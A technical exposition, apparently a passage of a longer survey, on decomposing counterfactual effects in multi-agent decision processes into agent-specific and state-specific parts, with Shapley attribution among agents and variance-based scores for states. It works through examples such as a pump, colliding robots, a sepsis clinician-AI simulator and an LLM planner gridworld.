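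An agent-specific effect can mislead even when the simulator is perfect. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor. Robot 1 moves to the north side, and robot 2 sees this and moves to the south side, so they pass safely. Had robot 1 moved south, robot 2 would have moved north, and they would still have passed safely. The total effect of robot 1's choice is therefore zero. In the third world, however, robot 1 moves north and robot 2 also moves north, because that is what it would have done had robot 1 moved south. They collide. If a collision does 10 units of damage, the robot-2-specific effect is +10, even though robot 2 avoids the collision whichever way robot 1 goes. The effect correctly reflects that the outcome depends on robot 2's response, but it does not mean that robot 2 responded badly.

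There are also good reasons to measure effects in such a world. Once the effect agents' first-world actions are known, the third world is an ordinary intervention that sets a list of actions to constants. The first clinician never leaves a critical patient to the AI, but they could, and a change in hospital rules could require it. *Defining and estimating causal direct and indirect effects* (2015) points out that the mediator in Pearl's aspirin example is a treatment, which people can set to specific values. People can set actions too, whereas a mediator such as cholesterol is harder to set. A reviewer can also learn from the +4 that this patient would have done better if the clinician had accepted the AI's second recommendation.

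Nabi and Benkeser reach a similar result for mediation in general. They imagine a marker, fixed before treatment, that shows what a person's mediator would be under the reference treatment. In a vaccine trial, for example, it would show who would be infected without the vaccine. With such a marker, the nested counterfactual becomes a mixture of ordinary controlled effects, one for each kind of person. They do not claim that suitable markers exist in most settings. In an MMDP with known equations, the noise variables serve as the marker because they determine what each agent would have done, but this depends on the equations being right.

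Some mixed worlds are also easy to bring about. Robins and colleagues describe a trial of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness that can damage eyesight. Trial participants can visit a clinic that treats this side effect. People outside the trial have no such clinic and decide for themselves whether to buy the drug. A researcher could learn how patients would fare if they took the drug only if they would have chosen it outside the trial, but had access to the clinic, by letting people decide about the drug before telling them that a clinic is available.

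Robins and colleagues generalise this by splitting a treatment into two components, one that acts only through the mediator and one that acts only in other ways, which a future trial could set separately. An AI's recommendation splits naturally into what the clinician sees and what the patient receives if the clinician accepts. The split is harder over two steps because the patient's condition also informs the clinician. Researchers would have to show the clinician a patient recovering under E while the real patient received C. This is easy with software agents in a simulator, because researchers can record the agents' actions in one run and replay them in another.

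Steen and Vansteelandt describe another alternative, which replaces each person's own mediator value with a random draw from its distribution under the other treatment. This removes the need to know what the same person would have done in another world, but the mismatch remains. Under E, the first clinician always accepts F, so every draw is "accept", and the clinician still leaves a critical patient to the AI. Nabi and Benkeser also object that doctors would rarely adopt such a randomised rule, and that its effect need not reflect how the treatment works. The method is also a poor fit for questions about how this clinician would have responded in one particular run.

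An action can also change meaning when it is carried into a different state, so the effect can depend on how the model labels actions, even when the clinician, patient and outcomes are the same. For the clinician who always accepts, the effect is 0 if the model records the action as "accept". If the model records the treatment given, the first-world action is "give E". The patient then receives E in the third world even though the AI recommended C, and the effect is +6.

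Language-model agents make this problem worse. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, describe a text game in which option 2 means hiding from a bear in one scene and facing a lion in another. An agent that chose option 2 in the first scene was being cautious, so carrying option 2 over to the second would misrepresent its choice. Their method classifies the action by its meaning, such as cautious or courageous, then finds an action with that meaning in the new scene. They use it to predict what an agent would choose in a new situation, but an analyst could apply the same idea to agent-specific effects, carrying over the meaning of a response instead of its label. The analyst would have to decide which features of the response count as its meaning, and the size of the effect could depend on that decision.

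## Splitting the total effect between agents and environment

When every agent is an effect agent, the agent-specific effect includes all of the action's influence on the outcome through any agent's later actions. Triantafyllou and colleagues call this the total agent-specific effect, and in the later of their two papers they relate it to the total counterfactual effect. The difference between the two is generally not the effect that the action has through the environment alone, for the same reason that Pearl's natural direct and indirect effects do not generally add up to the total effect.

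### The three effects

Suppose agent i acted at step t, and let a be an alternative action. Once the noise is fixed, the outcome depends on the action at step t and on what all the agents do later. Two lists of interventions on the later actions are needed:

I: Aⱼₖ := Aⱼₖ(a) for every agent j and every step k > t

J: Aⱼₖ := τ(Aⱼₖ) for every agent j and every step k > t

Under I, all agents act as they would have after a. Under J, they repeat what they actually did. The three effects are:

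- Total agent-specific effect: tot-ASE = E[Y_I | τ] − τ(Y)
- State-specific effect: SSE = E[Y_(a,J) | τ] − τ(Y)
- Reverse state-specific effect: r-SSE = E[Y_I | τ] − E[Yₐ | τ]

For the total agent-specific effect, agent i's action at step t keeps its factual value and only the later actions change. For the state-specific effect, agent i takes action a at step t, but all agents then act as they did in the factual trajectory. The reverse state-specific effect starts from the run in which agent i took action a and all agents responded. It measures how much the outcome changes when the action at step t is returned to its factual value and those responses are kept.

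In the pump example, B's response is the only later action, so the total agent-specific effect of low pressure is the natural indirect effect, −8, and the state-specific effect is the natural direct effect, −7. The reverse state-specific effect is 2, the damage that returns if the pressure goes back up while the pump stays off.

### What counts as the environment's part

In an MMDP, each agent's action depends only on the current state and that agent's own noise. Agent i's action at step t can therefore influence the other agents only by changing the next state, Sₜ₊₁. If the alternative action would have left that state unchanged, every agent would have seen the same states and taken the same actions from then on, and the total effect would be zero.

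The action's whole influence, on agents and environment alike, passes through the next state, Sₜ₊₁, and the split concerns what happens after that. The state-specific effect is the effect the change in Sₜ₊₁ would have if it spread from state to state while no agent reacted to it. The total agent-specific effect also depends on the environment, because the agents' changed actions can alter the outcome only by altering later states. "The environment's part" is therefore shorthand for the effect that remains when we hold the later actions fixed.

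The remainder depends on how the model labels those actions. For the clinician who accepts every recommendation, the whole effect of +6 is attributed to the environment if the model records the action as "accept", and to the agents if it records the treatment given.

### The theorem

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that the three effects and the total counterfactual effect always satisfy

TCFE = tot-ASE − r-SSE.

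The proof is the one for Pearl's identity, with all the later actions of all the agents treated as a single mediator. Adding and subtracting E[Y_I | τ], the expected outcome when only the later actions change, gives

TCFE = {E[Y_I | τ] − τ(Y)} − {E[Y_I | τ] − E[Yₐ | τ]}.

The first pair of braces contains the total agent-specific effect, and the second contains the reverse state-specific effect. For the pump, the total effect is −8 − 2 = −10.

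The theorem holds separately for each setting of the noise, so it needs no assumption about how the noise behaves. Such assumptions matter only for estimating the terms.

In the failed sepsis treatment, giving vasopressors at step 10 would have led to an 82% chance of success. Triantafyllou and colleagues attribute 45.6% of this effect to the later responses of the clinician and the AI, and 54.4% to the direct influence on the patient's state. Because the factual outcome was 0, the agents' part is the probability, about 37%, that the treatment would have worked if the patient had still received ventilation at step 10 but the clinician and the AI had then acted as they would have after vasopressors.

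### Two orders and two answers

The theorem changes the agents' responses first and the environment second. As with Pearl's identity, one can equally well start with the environment. For the pump, the two orders give:

| Order | Agents' part | Environment's part | Share due to B's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents first (the theorem) | −8 | −2 | 80% |
| Environment first | −3 | −7 | 30% |

The 5 units of interaction count toward whichever change comes first, so the theorem's order assigns them to the agents. When there is no interaction, the order makes no difference. For example, when the clinician looks only at the patient, the total effect of +10 splits into +4 for the agents and +6 for the environment in either order.

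Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, argue that having two answers is not a defect of the method. Asking how much of an effect went through the mediator assumes that the effect consists of two parts that do not interact, which may not be true. They suggest choosing the order by the purpose of the analysis. Researchers who take the direct effect for granted and want to know whether there is also a mediated effect should change the direct path first. Those who take the mediated effect for granted and want to know whether there is any other effect should change the mediator first. Those who only want to describe the effect should report both orders.

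By this rule, the theorem's order suits an investigator who already accepts that other agents' responses mattered and wants to know whether the action also had an effect of its own. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that researchers more often have the opposite question, and they had not come across a methodological paper that presented only the mediator-first order. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke*, for example, uses the opposite convention. Its natural indirect effect through the venules (very small veins) includes the part of smoking's effect that requires both smoking and the wider venules it causes. The same convention would assign −3 to B's response.

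A better defence of the theorem's order comes from Pearl's *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (2014), which Triantafyllou and colleagues cite for the interpretation of their result. Pearl distinguishes the part of an effect that mediation explains, which the mediator's response would produce alone, from the part owed to mediation, which would disappear if the mediator could not respond. B's response explains 80% of the pump effect, because stopping the pump at high pressure would have prevented 8 of the 10 units. Only 30% is owed to it, because low pressure would still have prevented 7 units if B had left the pump running.

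Pearl illustrates the difference with a training programme that raises the share of students who pass an exam from 24% to 70%, partly by getting them to do more homework. Without the programme, the extra homework would have raised the pass rate by only 3.5 percentage points, about 8% of the gain. But if the programme had not increased homework, the gain would have been 14 points, or 30%, smaller. The 8% figure is the one to use when considering whether to replace the programme with a cheap homework campaign, and the 30% figure applies if the worry is that students will stop doing the extra homework.

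The theorem's order is therefore the right one for asking what the agents' responses alone would have done. It also lets Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the agents' part among individual agents, because it measures that part from the factual trajectory, as all agent-specific effects are measured.

It is less suitable for comparing the agents with the environment. Pearl objects to defining an indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect, because the two parts then describe changes under different conditions. The same objection applies here with the roles exchanged. The agents' −8 is a change from the factual run, but the environment's −2 is a change from a run in which the agents have already responded. Readers of "80% agents, 20% environment" will probably conclude that the pressure mattered little by itself. When both effects are measured from the factual run, the agents'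 is −8 and the environment's is −7.

Dividing −8 and −7 each by their sum would treat the two effects alike and give B's response a 53% share. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* describes earlier work by Albert and Nelson that computed shares this way for several causal paths, and notes that this sum does not in general equal the total effect. In the pump example, the shares would be fractions of 15 units, but there were only 10 units of damage to prevent.

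The theorem's shares also change if the factual and alternative runs are swapped. Suppose A had chosen low pressure, so that nothing went wrong, and an investigator asks what high pressure would have done. The total effect is +10. Starting the pump at low pressure would add only 3 units, so the agents' part is 3 and the environment's part is 7. B's response therefore accounts for 30% of the effect, compared with 80% after an accident, although the investigator is comparing the same two runs.

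With a stronger interaction, the total agent-specific effect can be zero even when the damage depends on the other agents' response. Suppose only the combination of pressure and pump does damage, so that Y = 5SB, and A again chose low pressure. High pressure would have led B to start the pump and caused 5 units of damage. The pump alone would have done nothing, so the total agent-specific effect is 0 and, by the theorem, the environment's part is all 5 units. Yet high pressure would have caused no damage without B's response.

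The order can determine the sign of each part. In the corridor example, the robots pass safely whichever way robot 1 goes, so the total effect is zero. If we change robot 2's response first, the robots collide, which does 10 units of damage. Changing robot 1's move then prevents the collision, so the agents' part is +10 and the environment's part is −10. If we change robot 1's move first, robot 1 ends up in robot 2's way, so the environment's part is +10. Changing robot 2's response then moves it out of the way, so the agents' part is −10. The second account is much closer to how most people would describe what robot 2 does.

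An analyst can avoid choosing an order by reporting the total effect, the total agent-specific effect and the state-specific effect. Readers can calculate both splits from these three numbers, as well as the interaction, which is the total effect minus the other two. For the pump, the interaction is −10 − (−8) − (−7) = 5. If the interaction is large compared with the total effect, a single percentage for the agents' share means little unless it is reported with the question it answers.

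### Parts that cancel

Large parts of the total effect can also cancel without any interaction. Suppose high pressure raises the level in a tank by 4 units and B's pump lowers it by 4, so that Y = 4S − 4B, where Y is the level relative to normal. If B runs the pump only at high pressure, Y is 0 at both pressures, so the total effect of low pressure is zero.

With high pressure and the pump off, the level would be 4, so the total agent-specific effect is +4. With low pressure and the pump on, it would be −4, so the state-specific effect is −4. The reverse state-specific effect is 4, and the theorem gives 4 − 4 = 0. In both orders, B's response fully offsets A's action. An investigator who looked only for actions with large total effects would miss A's action, although the tank would overfill if B failed to respond.

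Percentage shares of the total effect are informative only if the agents' and environment's parts have the same sign. They are undefined when the total is zero and hard to interpret when it is small. If the pump lowered the level by 3.9 units instead of 4, the total effect of low pressure would be −0.1, the environment's share would be 4,000%, and the agents' share would be −3,900%.

### A planner and two actors

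Triantafyllou and colleagues test the split in the gridworld where a language model, the planner, directs two actors that deliver coloured objects. Two boxes each hold two randomly coloured objects, and an actor can take one object. Delivering a pink object to the pink location earns 180 points, and delivering a green one to the green location earns 150. The planner is a version of Llama 2, and the actors were trained with deep reinforcement learning to carry out eight simple orders such as "pickup green" or "goto pink". A third component, the reporter, sends the planner the contents of the boxes and what each actor is carrying.

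Each move deducts 0.2 points, and coloured cells carry random penalties. The penalty for a pink cell is 30, 50 or 70 points, or 5, 15 or 25 if the actor carries a pink object. For a green cell, it is 30, 40 or 50 points, or 5, 10 or 15 if the actor carries a green object. In the factual run, both actors fetched and delivered pink objects, as the planner had instructed.

The main experiment forces actor 2 to disobey and take the green object, which changes its route but not what actor 1 does. The two printed runs and the list of penalties are enough to work out the split for one sample. On the pink route, actor 2 lost 25 points on each of four pink cells, and under the same noise it would have lost 70 on each with a green object. On the green route, it lost 10, 15, 15 and 15 points, and would have lost 40, 50, 50 and 50 with a pink object.

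| Object actor 2 carries | Route actor 2 takes | Its penalties on coloured cells | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink | Pink (factual run) | 100 | 183.2 |
| Pink | Green | 190 | 64.0 |
| Green | Pink | 280 | 3.2 |
| Green | Green (alternative run) | 55 | 199.0 |

The total effect is +15.8. The total agent-specific effect is 64.0 − 183.2 = −119.2, and the state-specific effect is 3.2 − 183.2 = −180. Each change alone would have made the outcome much worse, but the two together improve it slightly, because the penalties are low only when the object matches the route. The reverse state-specific effect is 64.0 − 199.0 = −135, so the theorem gives a total effect of −119.2 − (−135) = 15.8. As in the corridor, the signs depend on which change comes first. Starting with the environment instead gives −180 for the environment and +195.8 for the agents.

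The two mixed rows follow Triantafyllou and colleagues' description, which changes only the penalties. Under the game's rules, an object earns its reward only at the location of its own colour. Applied strictly, this rule would also remove the delivery reward from both mixed runs, making both effects more negative.

Triantafyllou and colleagues' own figures are averages over many samples, with later rewards discounted. They find that the total agent-specific and state-specific effects do not add up to the total effect, which is informative about this environment. They also find that the theorem's two terms do add up to it, but this was almost certain because they compute the reverse state-specific effect from the same runs as the total effect and the total agent-specific effect.

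A further experiment leaves actor 2 free and instead forces the planner, one step earlier, to order actor 2 to take the green object. Actor 2 obeys, and everything that follows is the same as when it disobeyed, so the total effect doesn't change. The printed sample has a reward of 209.0 instead of 199.0 only because the penalty for each of two green cells happened to be 10 points instead of 15.

When the analysis starts from the planner's order, the state-specific effect and its reverse are both zero, and the whole effect runs through actor 2's response. The order changes the instruction actor 2 sees, but the reward does not change if actor 2 still picks up the pink object and takes the pink route. When the analysis starts from actor 2's choice to pick up the green object, part of the effect runs through the environment, because actor 2 is still carrying that object when the later actions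 are held fixed. The splits differ because picking up the green object is a response to the order in the first analysis and the action under study in the second. Two interventions with identical consequences can therefore have different splits, which matters for blame when one agent gives an order and another carries it out.

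## Dividing the two parts among individual agents and states

The theorem gives one figure for all the agents together and one for the environment. Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the agents' figure among individual agents using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result. They divide the environment's figure among the states that follow the action, according to how much uncertainty arises at each one. The agents' scores are averages of differences between agent-specific effects and can be taken roughly at face value. The states' scores are easier to misread because they do not show how much of the effect each state passed on.

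### Single-agent effects need not add up

In the three-agent pump example, B's response alone changes the damage by −8 and C's alone by −4. If both respond, the damage falls from 14 to 2, a change of −12. The two effects add up only because the open valve adds 4 units whether or not the pump is running. In the sepsis simulator, the sum of the clinician's and the AI's separate effects differed from their joint effect by up to 95%.

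Suppose A gave B and C an instruction, both carried it out, and harm followed (Y = 1). Had A worded the instruction differently, both would have refused. The agent-specific effects of the different wording depend on how the harm comes about:

| | Only B refuses | Only C refuses | Both refuse | Sum of the single effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm needs both B and C | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Either B or C suffices | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

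If the harm needs both agents, the single effects count it twice. If either agent suffices, they miss it altogether.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) shows that the same failure can produce both errors. Its method tests whether a step caused a language-model agent to fail by having the model decide again at that step. Suppose a failure needs two bad steps. If the other step stays bad, each step looks fully responsible, and the two effects add up to about 2. If the model also decides again at the other step, each looks irrelevant, and the effects add up to about 0. Shah uses the Shapley value to split the responsibility equally between the two steps. In a test with a known answer, it gave them 0.44 and 0.45 and gave an irrelevant third step about 0. The sum was 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91.

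### The Shapley value

The Shapley value of agent j averages the difference that j's response makes, given which other agents have already responded:

φⱼ = Σ_S w_S × (ASE_{S∪{j}} − ASE_S), with w_S = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

The sum runs over every set S of agents that leaves out j, including the empty set, for which the effect is 0 because every agent repeats its factual actions. The weights correspond to switching the agents one at a time, in a random order, from their factual actions to the actions they would have taken after the alternative. Agent j's score is the average change in the outcome when its turn comes.

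A takes no later action in the example, so it scores 0 and does not affect the other scores. That leaves two orders, and B's score is

φ_B = ½ ASE_{B} + ½ (ASE_{B,C} − ASE_{C}).

If the harm needs both agents, this score is ½(−1) + ½(−1 + 1) = −0.5. If either agent alone is enough to cause the harm, it is ½(0) + ½(−1 − 0) = −0.5. C's score is also −0.5 in both cases.

Triantafyllou and colleagues justify this rule with four properties:

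- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the total agent-specific effect.
- **Invariance:** an agent whose response never changes the outcome, whichever other agents have responded, scores 0.
- **Symmetry:** two agents whose responses always make the same difference get the same score.
- **Contribution monotonicity:** if an agent's response makes at least as large a difference in one model as in another, for every set of other agents, its score is at least as large too.

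Young's 1985 theorem shows that no other rule has all four properties. Invariance follows from the other three. In a model where no agent's response makes any difference, efficiency and symmetry give every agent 0. Monotonicity then gives 0, in every other model, to each agent whose response makes no difference there.

Symmetry is the most debatable of the four because it ignores who acted first and who knew what. Saha, Rathore and colleagues note the objection in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) that symmetrical methods can obscure known causal relationships. One alternative is to use only orders that match the causal order. But agents in an MMDP usually act many times each, so there is no single order of agents.

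### What equal scores hide

The two cases need different remedies, even though both give the agents scores of −0.5 and −0.5. If the harm requires both agents, making either one refuse would prevent it, but if either agent alone can cause it, both have to refuse.

The Shapley interaction index does. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) builds it from the quantity

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S),

where v is the value that a set of players achieves. A positive index means that players i and j complement each other, and a negative one means that they are redundant. Let v be the amount of harm that a set of refusals prevents. If the harm needs both agents, the index is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, since one refusal makes the other redundant. If either agent suffices, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. With more than two agents, the index is an average over the sets S, so an index of zero means, as *Shapley Value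 Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) puts it, only that there is no interaction on average. With two agents, it is just as easy to report the three effects in the table.

A score of 0 can also be misleading. Invariance guarantees that an agent that makes no difference scores 0, but an agent that makes a large difference can score 0 too. Suppose two robots in a corridor receive a signal to keep left, and they pass safely. If the signal had been to keep right, both would have switched sides and again passed safely. If only one of them switches, they collide and do 10 units of damage. Each single effect is +10 and the joint effect is 0, so each robot scores ½(10) + ½(0 − 10) = 0.

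The scores also depend on what counts as one agent. Suppose the harm needs both B and C, and C's operator replaces C with two agents, both of which must cooperate for the harm to occur. Any of the three agents could now prevent the harm by refusing, so each scores −1/3. The operator's share has risen from a half to two thirds, even though its two agents together do exactly what C did.

The Shapley value attributes an effect to the agent that carries out a response, even if another agent decided on it, so an agent that only directs others scores 0. When Triantafyllou and colleagues force actor 2 in the gridworld to pick up the green object, the Shapley value attributes the entire total agent-specific effect to actor 2. Actor 1 scores 0 because it would have done the same thing anyway. The planner would have responded by sending actor 2 to the green delivery point, but it also scores 0 because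 its orders cannot change the environment directly. If actor 2 repeats its factual actions, the new order changes nothing, and if actor 2 takes the green route, its actions already reflect the new order.

The Shapley formula also does not specify what the agents outside the set S do. In agent-specific effects, they repeat their factual actions. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, instead assume that they do whatever makes the harm least likely. In their example, two vehicles approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have given vehicle 1 an 80% chance of stopping and vehicle 2 a 40% chance, so the probability of a crash is 0.2 if only vehicle 1 brakes, 0.6 if only vehicle 2 does, and 0.12 if both do. Vehicle 1 scores 0.64 and vehicle 2 scores 0.24, which add up to 0.88,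 the amount by which the crash probability would have fallen if both had braked.

Mu and Najib's method divides responsibility according to what the agents could have prevented, whereas agent-specific effects measure how a particular action changes the outcome through the agents' responses to it. A vehicle that never brakes, whatever the others do, has an agent-specific effect of 0 because it never responds, but it can still bear most of the responsibility under Mu and Najib's method because it could have braked.

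### The cost of many agents

An exact calculation needs an agent-specific effect for every non-empty set of agents. Five agents have 31 such sets, and twenty have more than a million. This growth matters less when the agents are slow to run, as language models are, because they make their decisions only once for each setting of the noise, in the run that follows the alternative action. Every set S reuses those decisions, so only the environment has to run again.

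With many agents, sampling is still necessary. The simplest method, permutation sampling, draws random orders of the agents, switches the agents one at a time in each order, and averages the changes for each agent. The changes in each order add up to the whole effect, so the estimated scores do too, if every step uses the same noise samples.

Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest a different method, from *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019), which evaluates random sets of agents and uses the results to estimate the differences between the agents' scores. For a given accuracy, the number of evaluations grows roughly as n(log n)², compared with n² log n for permutation sampling. The method requires the effects to have known limits, as they do in both of Triantafyllou and colleagues' environments.

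The advantage may not appear in practice. Wang and Jia (2023) report in *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* that several later studies found no clear gain over permutation sampling, which measures each contribution directly, so its estimates vary less when there are few players. A newer approach fits a prediction model to the sampled values and corrects the model's errors with further sampling. In tests reported in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), a version using decision trees could beat the previous best method by several orders of magnitude, given enough samples and a good fit.

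### Intrinsic contributions

Scoring each state by how much of the environment's effect passes through it would give every state between the action and the outcome a score of 100%. The reverse state-specific effect compares two runs with identical later actions, so any difference between them can only travel from one state to the next. Resetting any one of those states would therefore remove the whole difference.

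Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, offer a measure that counts only what a variable adds to what it inherits. In their example of three trains, a delay to A delays B, which then delays C. Suppose each train passes on its full delay, and the trains add independent delays of their own with variances of 6 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. C's total delay then has a variance of 10. If B always arrived on time, this variance would fall by 9, but B's intrinsic contribution is only 3 because B inherited the other 6 from A.

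The definition uses the noise variables of the structural causal model. Substituting the equations into one another expresses the target Y entirely in terms of noise. If the noise variables in a set T are already known, the intrinsic causal contribution of Xⱼ is the further reduction in uncertainty from learning its noise variable Uⱼ:

ICC(Xⱼ → Y | T) = Var(Y | U_T) − Var(Y | U_T, Uⱼ).

Each term is the average variance that remains in Y once the listed noise is known. Janzing and colleagues also allow other measures of uncertainty, such as entropy. A variable that copies its cause has no noise of its own, so it contributes nothing.

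They chose uncertainty rather than the average because, they argue, a train delay that is large on average is a flaw in the timetable, while one that varies a lot points to problems in running the train. The choice matters because Triantafyllou and colleagues use the measure to divide an average.

Nobody can set a system's noise directly, so Janzing and colleagues interpret the measure through structure-preserving interventions. An ordinary intervention fixes B's delay at some value regardless of A's. In a structure-preserving intervention, the experimenter observes A's delay, draws B's extra delay from its usual distribution, and sets B's delay to the value B's equation gives for those two inputs. The records of all three trains would look as they normally do. But the experimenter knows the extra delay, and because it was drawn at random, any association between it and C's delay must be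 an effect of B.

This measure leaves out failures to correct someone else's mistake. In another example from the same paper, three authors each add a section to a document and pass it on. Each author's intrinsic contribution is the section they wrote. But the last author could also have corrected errors in the first two sections, and an ordinary intervention on the final document would include that ability. Janzing and colleagues regard both as valid senses of influence.

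A variable's contribution can depend on which noise is already known. Janzing and colleagues usually remove this dependence by Shapley averaging over all orders, but they accept a single order for a process in which time provides the only causal order. Saarela and Karvanen (2026), in *Graph-based causal variance decompositions*, warn that different orders correspond to different scientific questions.

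Another benefit of using causal order, Saha and colleagues point out, is that the contributions depend only on observed probabilities, provided that there are no hidden common causes. In other orders, they can depend on which equations the analyst assumes. For example, suppose Y is a random one-bit message X, encrypted with a random one-bit key. To anyone without the key, Y looks like a coin toss unrelated to X, so a model in which Y really is an unrelated coin toss fits the same data. The Shapley version gives X a contribution of half a bit in the encryption model and zero in the coin-toss model.

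### Scores for the states

Triantafyllou and colleagues apply this measure to the difference between the two counterfactual outcomes in the reverse state-specific effect:

D = Y_I − Yₐ.

In both, the agents' later actions are those that would have followed the alternative action a, but only in Yₐ does agent i actually take a. The average of D given τ is the reverse state-specific effect (r-SSE). The calculation has three steps:

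1. Find the variance of D that remains after taking τ into account.
2. Go through the states in time order. At each state Sₖ, add its noise to what is known, along with the noise of the actions taken in it, and record the fall in variance, ICCₖ.
3. Give the state that fraction of the reverse state-specific effect:

ψₖ = (ICCₖ / Var(D | τ)) × r-SSE.

Once all the noise is known, no variance remains, so the falls add up to the original variance. States up to and including the one in which agent i acted are the same in both runs and score 0. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore prove that the scores of the states after the action add up to the reverse state-specific effect, as long as the variance is not zero. Combined with the Shapley values, this divides the total counterfactual effect completely:

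TCFE = Σⱼ φⱼ − Σₖ ψₖ.

The minus sign comes from the theorem, so a state with a positive ψₖ contributes negatively to the total effect.

Suppose the noise at one state contributes 9 to the variance of D, independent noise at a later state contributes 1, and the reverse state-specific effect is 4. Learning the earlier noise reduces the variance from 10 to 1, and then learning the later noise reduces it to 0. The earlier state therefore gets a score of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and the later one 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. This split depends only on the variance, so the scores would be the same even if the earlier state added nothing on average and the later one added all 4.

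As an extreme case, suppose the state just after the action passes on a difference of exactly 4, with no randomness. In one of the two runs, a later state adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. The average difference is still 4, and the later state contributes nothing to it. But the later state accounts for all the variance, so it scores 4 and the earlier state scores 0. The scores would be the same if the later state added or subtracted only 0.01.

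If the later state added no noise, the variance would be zero, and by definition every state would score 0. The same happens in the deterministic pump example, where the reverse state-specific effect of 2 is not assigned to any state. The variance can also be zero in a random environment if the record reveals the noise. For instance, Joe's exam result determined his noise exactly, so it left no uncertainty about what he would have scored with more homework. Noise that affects both runs equally also adds nothing to a state's score, because it cancels out of the difference.

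When noise terms interact, assigning credit in time order gives more of it to later states. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, one at each of two states, and D is 6 if they match and 2 if they differ. The variance of D is 4. Learning the first toss does not help to predict D, but then learning the second determines it, so the later state scores 4 and the earlier one 0. Reversing the order would swap these scores, and the Shapley average over both orders would give each state 2.

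The scores can also include randomness in the agents' actions. Suppose the patient's condition develops without randomness, but the clinician sometimes overrides the AI's recommendation. The alternative action would have led to a state that the clinician never faced in the factual run, so what the clinician would have done there cannot be inferred from the record. If that decision is the only source of uncertainty in D, the state in which the clinician would have made it gets the entire reverse state-specific effect. A reader would probably think the score is about the patient. Splitting each step in two, with the state's noise first and the actions' noise second, would separate the two sources.

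### Which unknown state matters for the estimate

Triantafyllou and colleagues interpret a state's score as how much more precise the estimate would become, in relative terms, if one could also predict what that state would have been. They do not claim that the score measures how much of the effect the state passed on. In the failed sepsis treatment, for example, knowing the patient's counterfactual state at step 13 would remove almost all the uncertainty. An investigator can use the scores to see where better information or a better model would help most.

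For that purpose, however, the shares of the variance are enough. Multiplying them by the reverse state-specific effect puts the scores in the same units as the agents' scores, which encourages readers to compare the two. It can also hide the information the scores are supposed to provide. Suppose D is +5 or −5 with equal probability, depending on a single state. Knowing that state would remove all uncertainty about D, but the average effect is 0, so the state scores 0. Reporting that the state accounts for 100% of the variance would avoid this problem.

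The gridworld has few sources of randomness, so it is a good place to check what the scores identify. The method gives non-zero scores to only four states, at the steps where actor 2 crosses coloured cells in the counterfactual run. Actor 1 also crosses coloured cells, but its penalties are the same in both runs, so they cancel.

The four scores decline over time. Triantafyllou and colleagues attribute this to the penalties being less certain at the earlier steps, citing their table of penalty probabilities. For the same noise, the penalty for crossing a green cell with a pink object is 25, 30 or 35 points larger than for crossing it with a green one. The cells differ only in the probability of the middle value. In the table, they are ordered from least to most predictable, as the explanation implies. The table does not account for discounting or for anything that could be learned about these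 penalties from the factual run.

| Probability of the middle penalty | Average difference | Variance of the difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −30 | 15 | −40.0 |
| 50% | −30 | 12.5 | −33.3 |
| 60% | −30 | 10 | −26.7 |
| 70% | −30 | 7.5 | −20.0 |
| **Total** | **−120** | **45** | **−120** |

All four cells make the same average difference, but the least predictable one scores twice as high as the most predictable one. The state in which actor 2 first holds the green object scores 0 because picking it up involves no chance. Yet what actor 2 is carrying is the only reason the penalties differ between the two runs.

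The states' scores are easier to compute for long runs than the Shapley value is for large numbers of agents. They need about one variance calculation per time step, or fewer if an analyst groups consecutive states. A group's score is the sum of its members' scores, because the falls in variance are calculated in a single order. If only one state matters much, a binary search can find it. The analyst checks how much variance remains once the noise in the first half of the run is known, keeps the half where most of the fall occurs, and repeats. For a run of 1,000 steps, this takes about 10 calculations.

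## Whether other agents' actions are frozen, respond, or follow new policies

A counterfactual about one agent's action must specify what the other agents do next. Their actions can be frozen as recorded, they can respond to the changed situation with their existing policies, or they can choose new policies because they know about the change. The state-specific effect uses frozen actions, the total counterfactual effect uses existing policies, and an agent-specific effect lets some agents respond with their existing policies while the rest stay frozen. None of these effects allows for new policies, which matter when the alternative is a lasting rule or habit that other agents would know about.

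### One inspector, three answers

An inspector checks a site for a hazard, which is present with probability 0.3, and reports "safe" or "unsafe". An executor sees only the report and decides whether to go ahead with a job. Going ahead gains 2 units if the site is safe and loses 10 if it is not, and holding back gains nothing. The inspector has always been honest, so the executor goes ahead when the report is "safe" and holds back otherwise. The average gain is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 units, and no harm occurs.

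Now suppose the inspector says "safe" every time.

| | Hazard (30%) | No hazard (70%) | Average | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest inspector | 0 | 2 | 1.4 | 0% |
| Always "safe", executor repeats its recorded actions | 0 | 2 | 1.4 | 0% |
| Always "safe", executor still trusts the report | −10 | 2 | −1.6 | 30% |
| Always "safe", executor knows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

With frozen actions, the false reports change nothing, because a report can affect the site only through an agent that acts on it. With an unchanged policy, the executor goes ahead at every hazardous site. An executor that knows about the habit of false reporting learns nothing from the report, so it holds back, because going ahead without knowing whether the site is hazardous would average −1.6.

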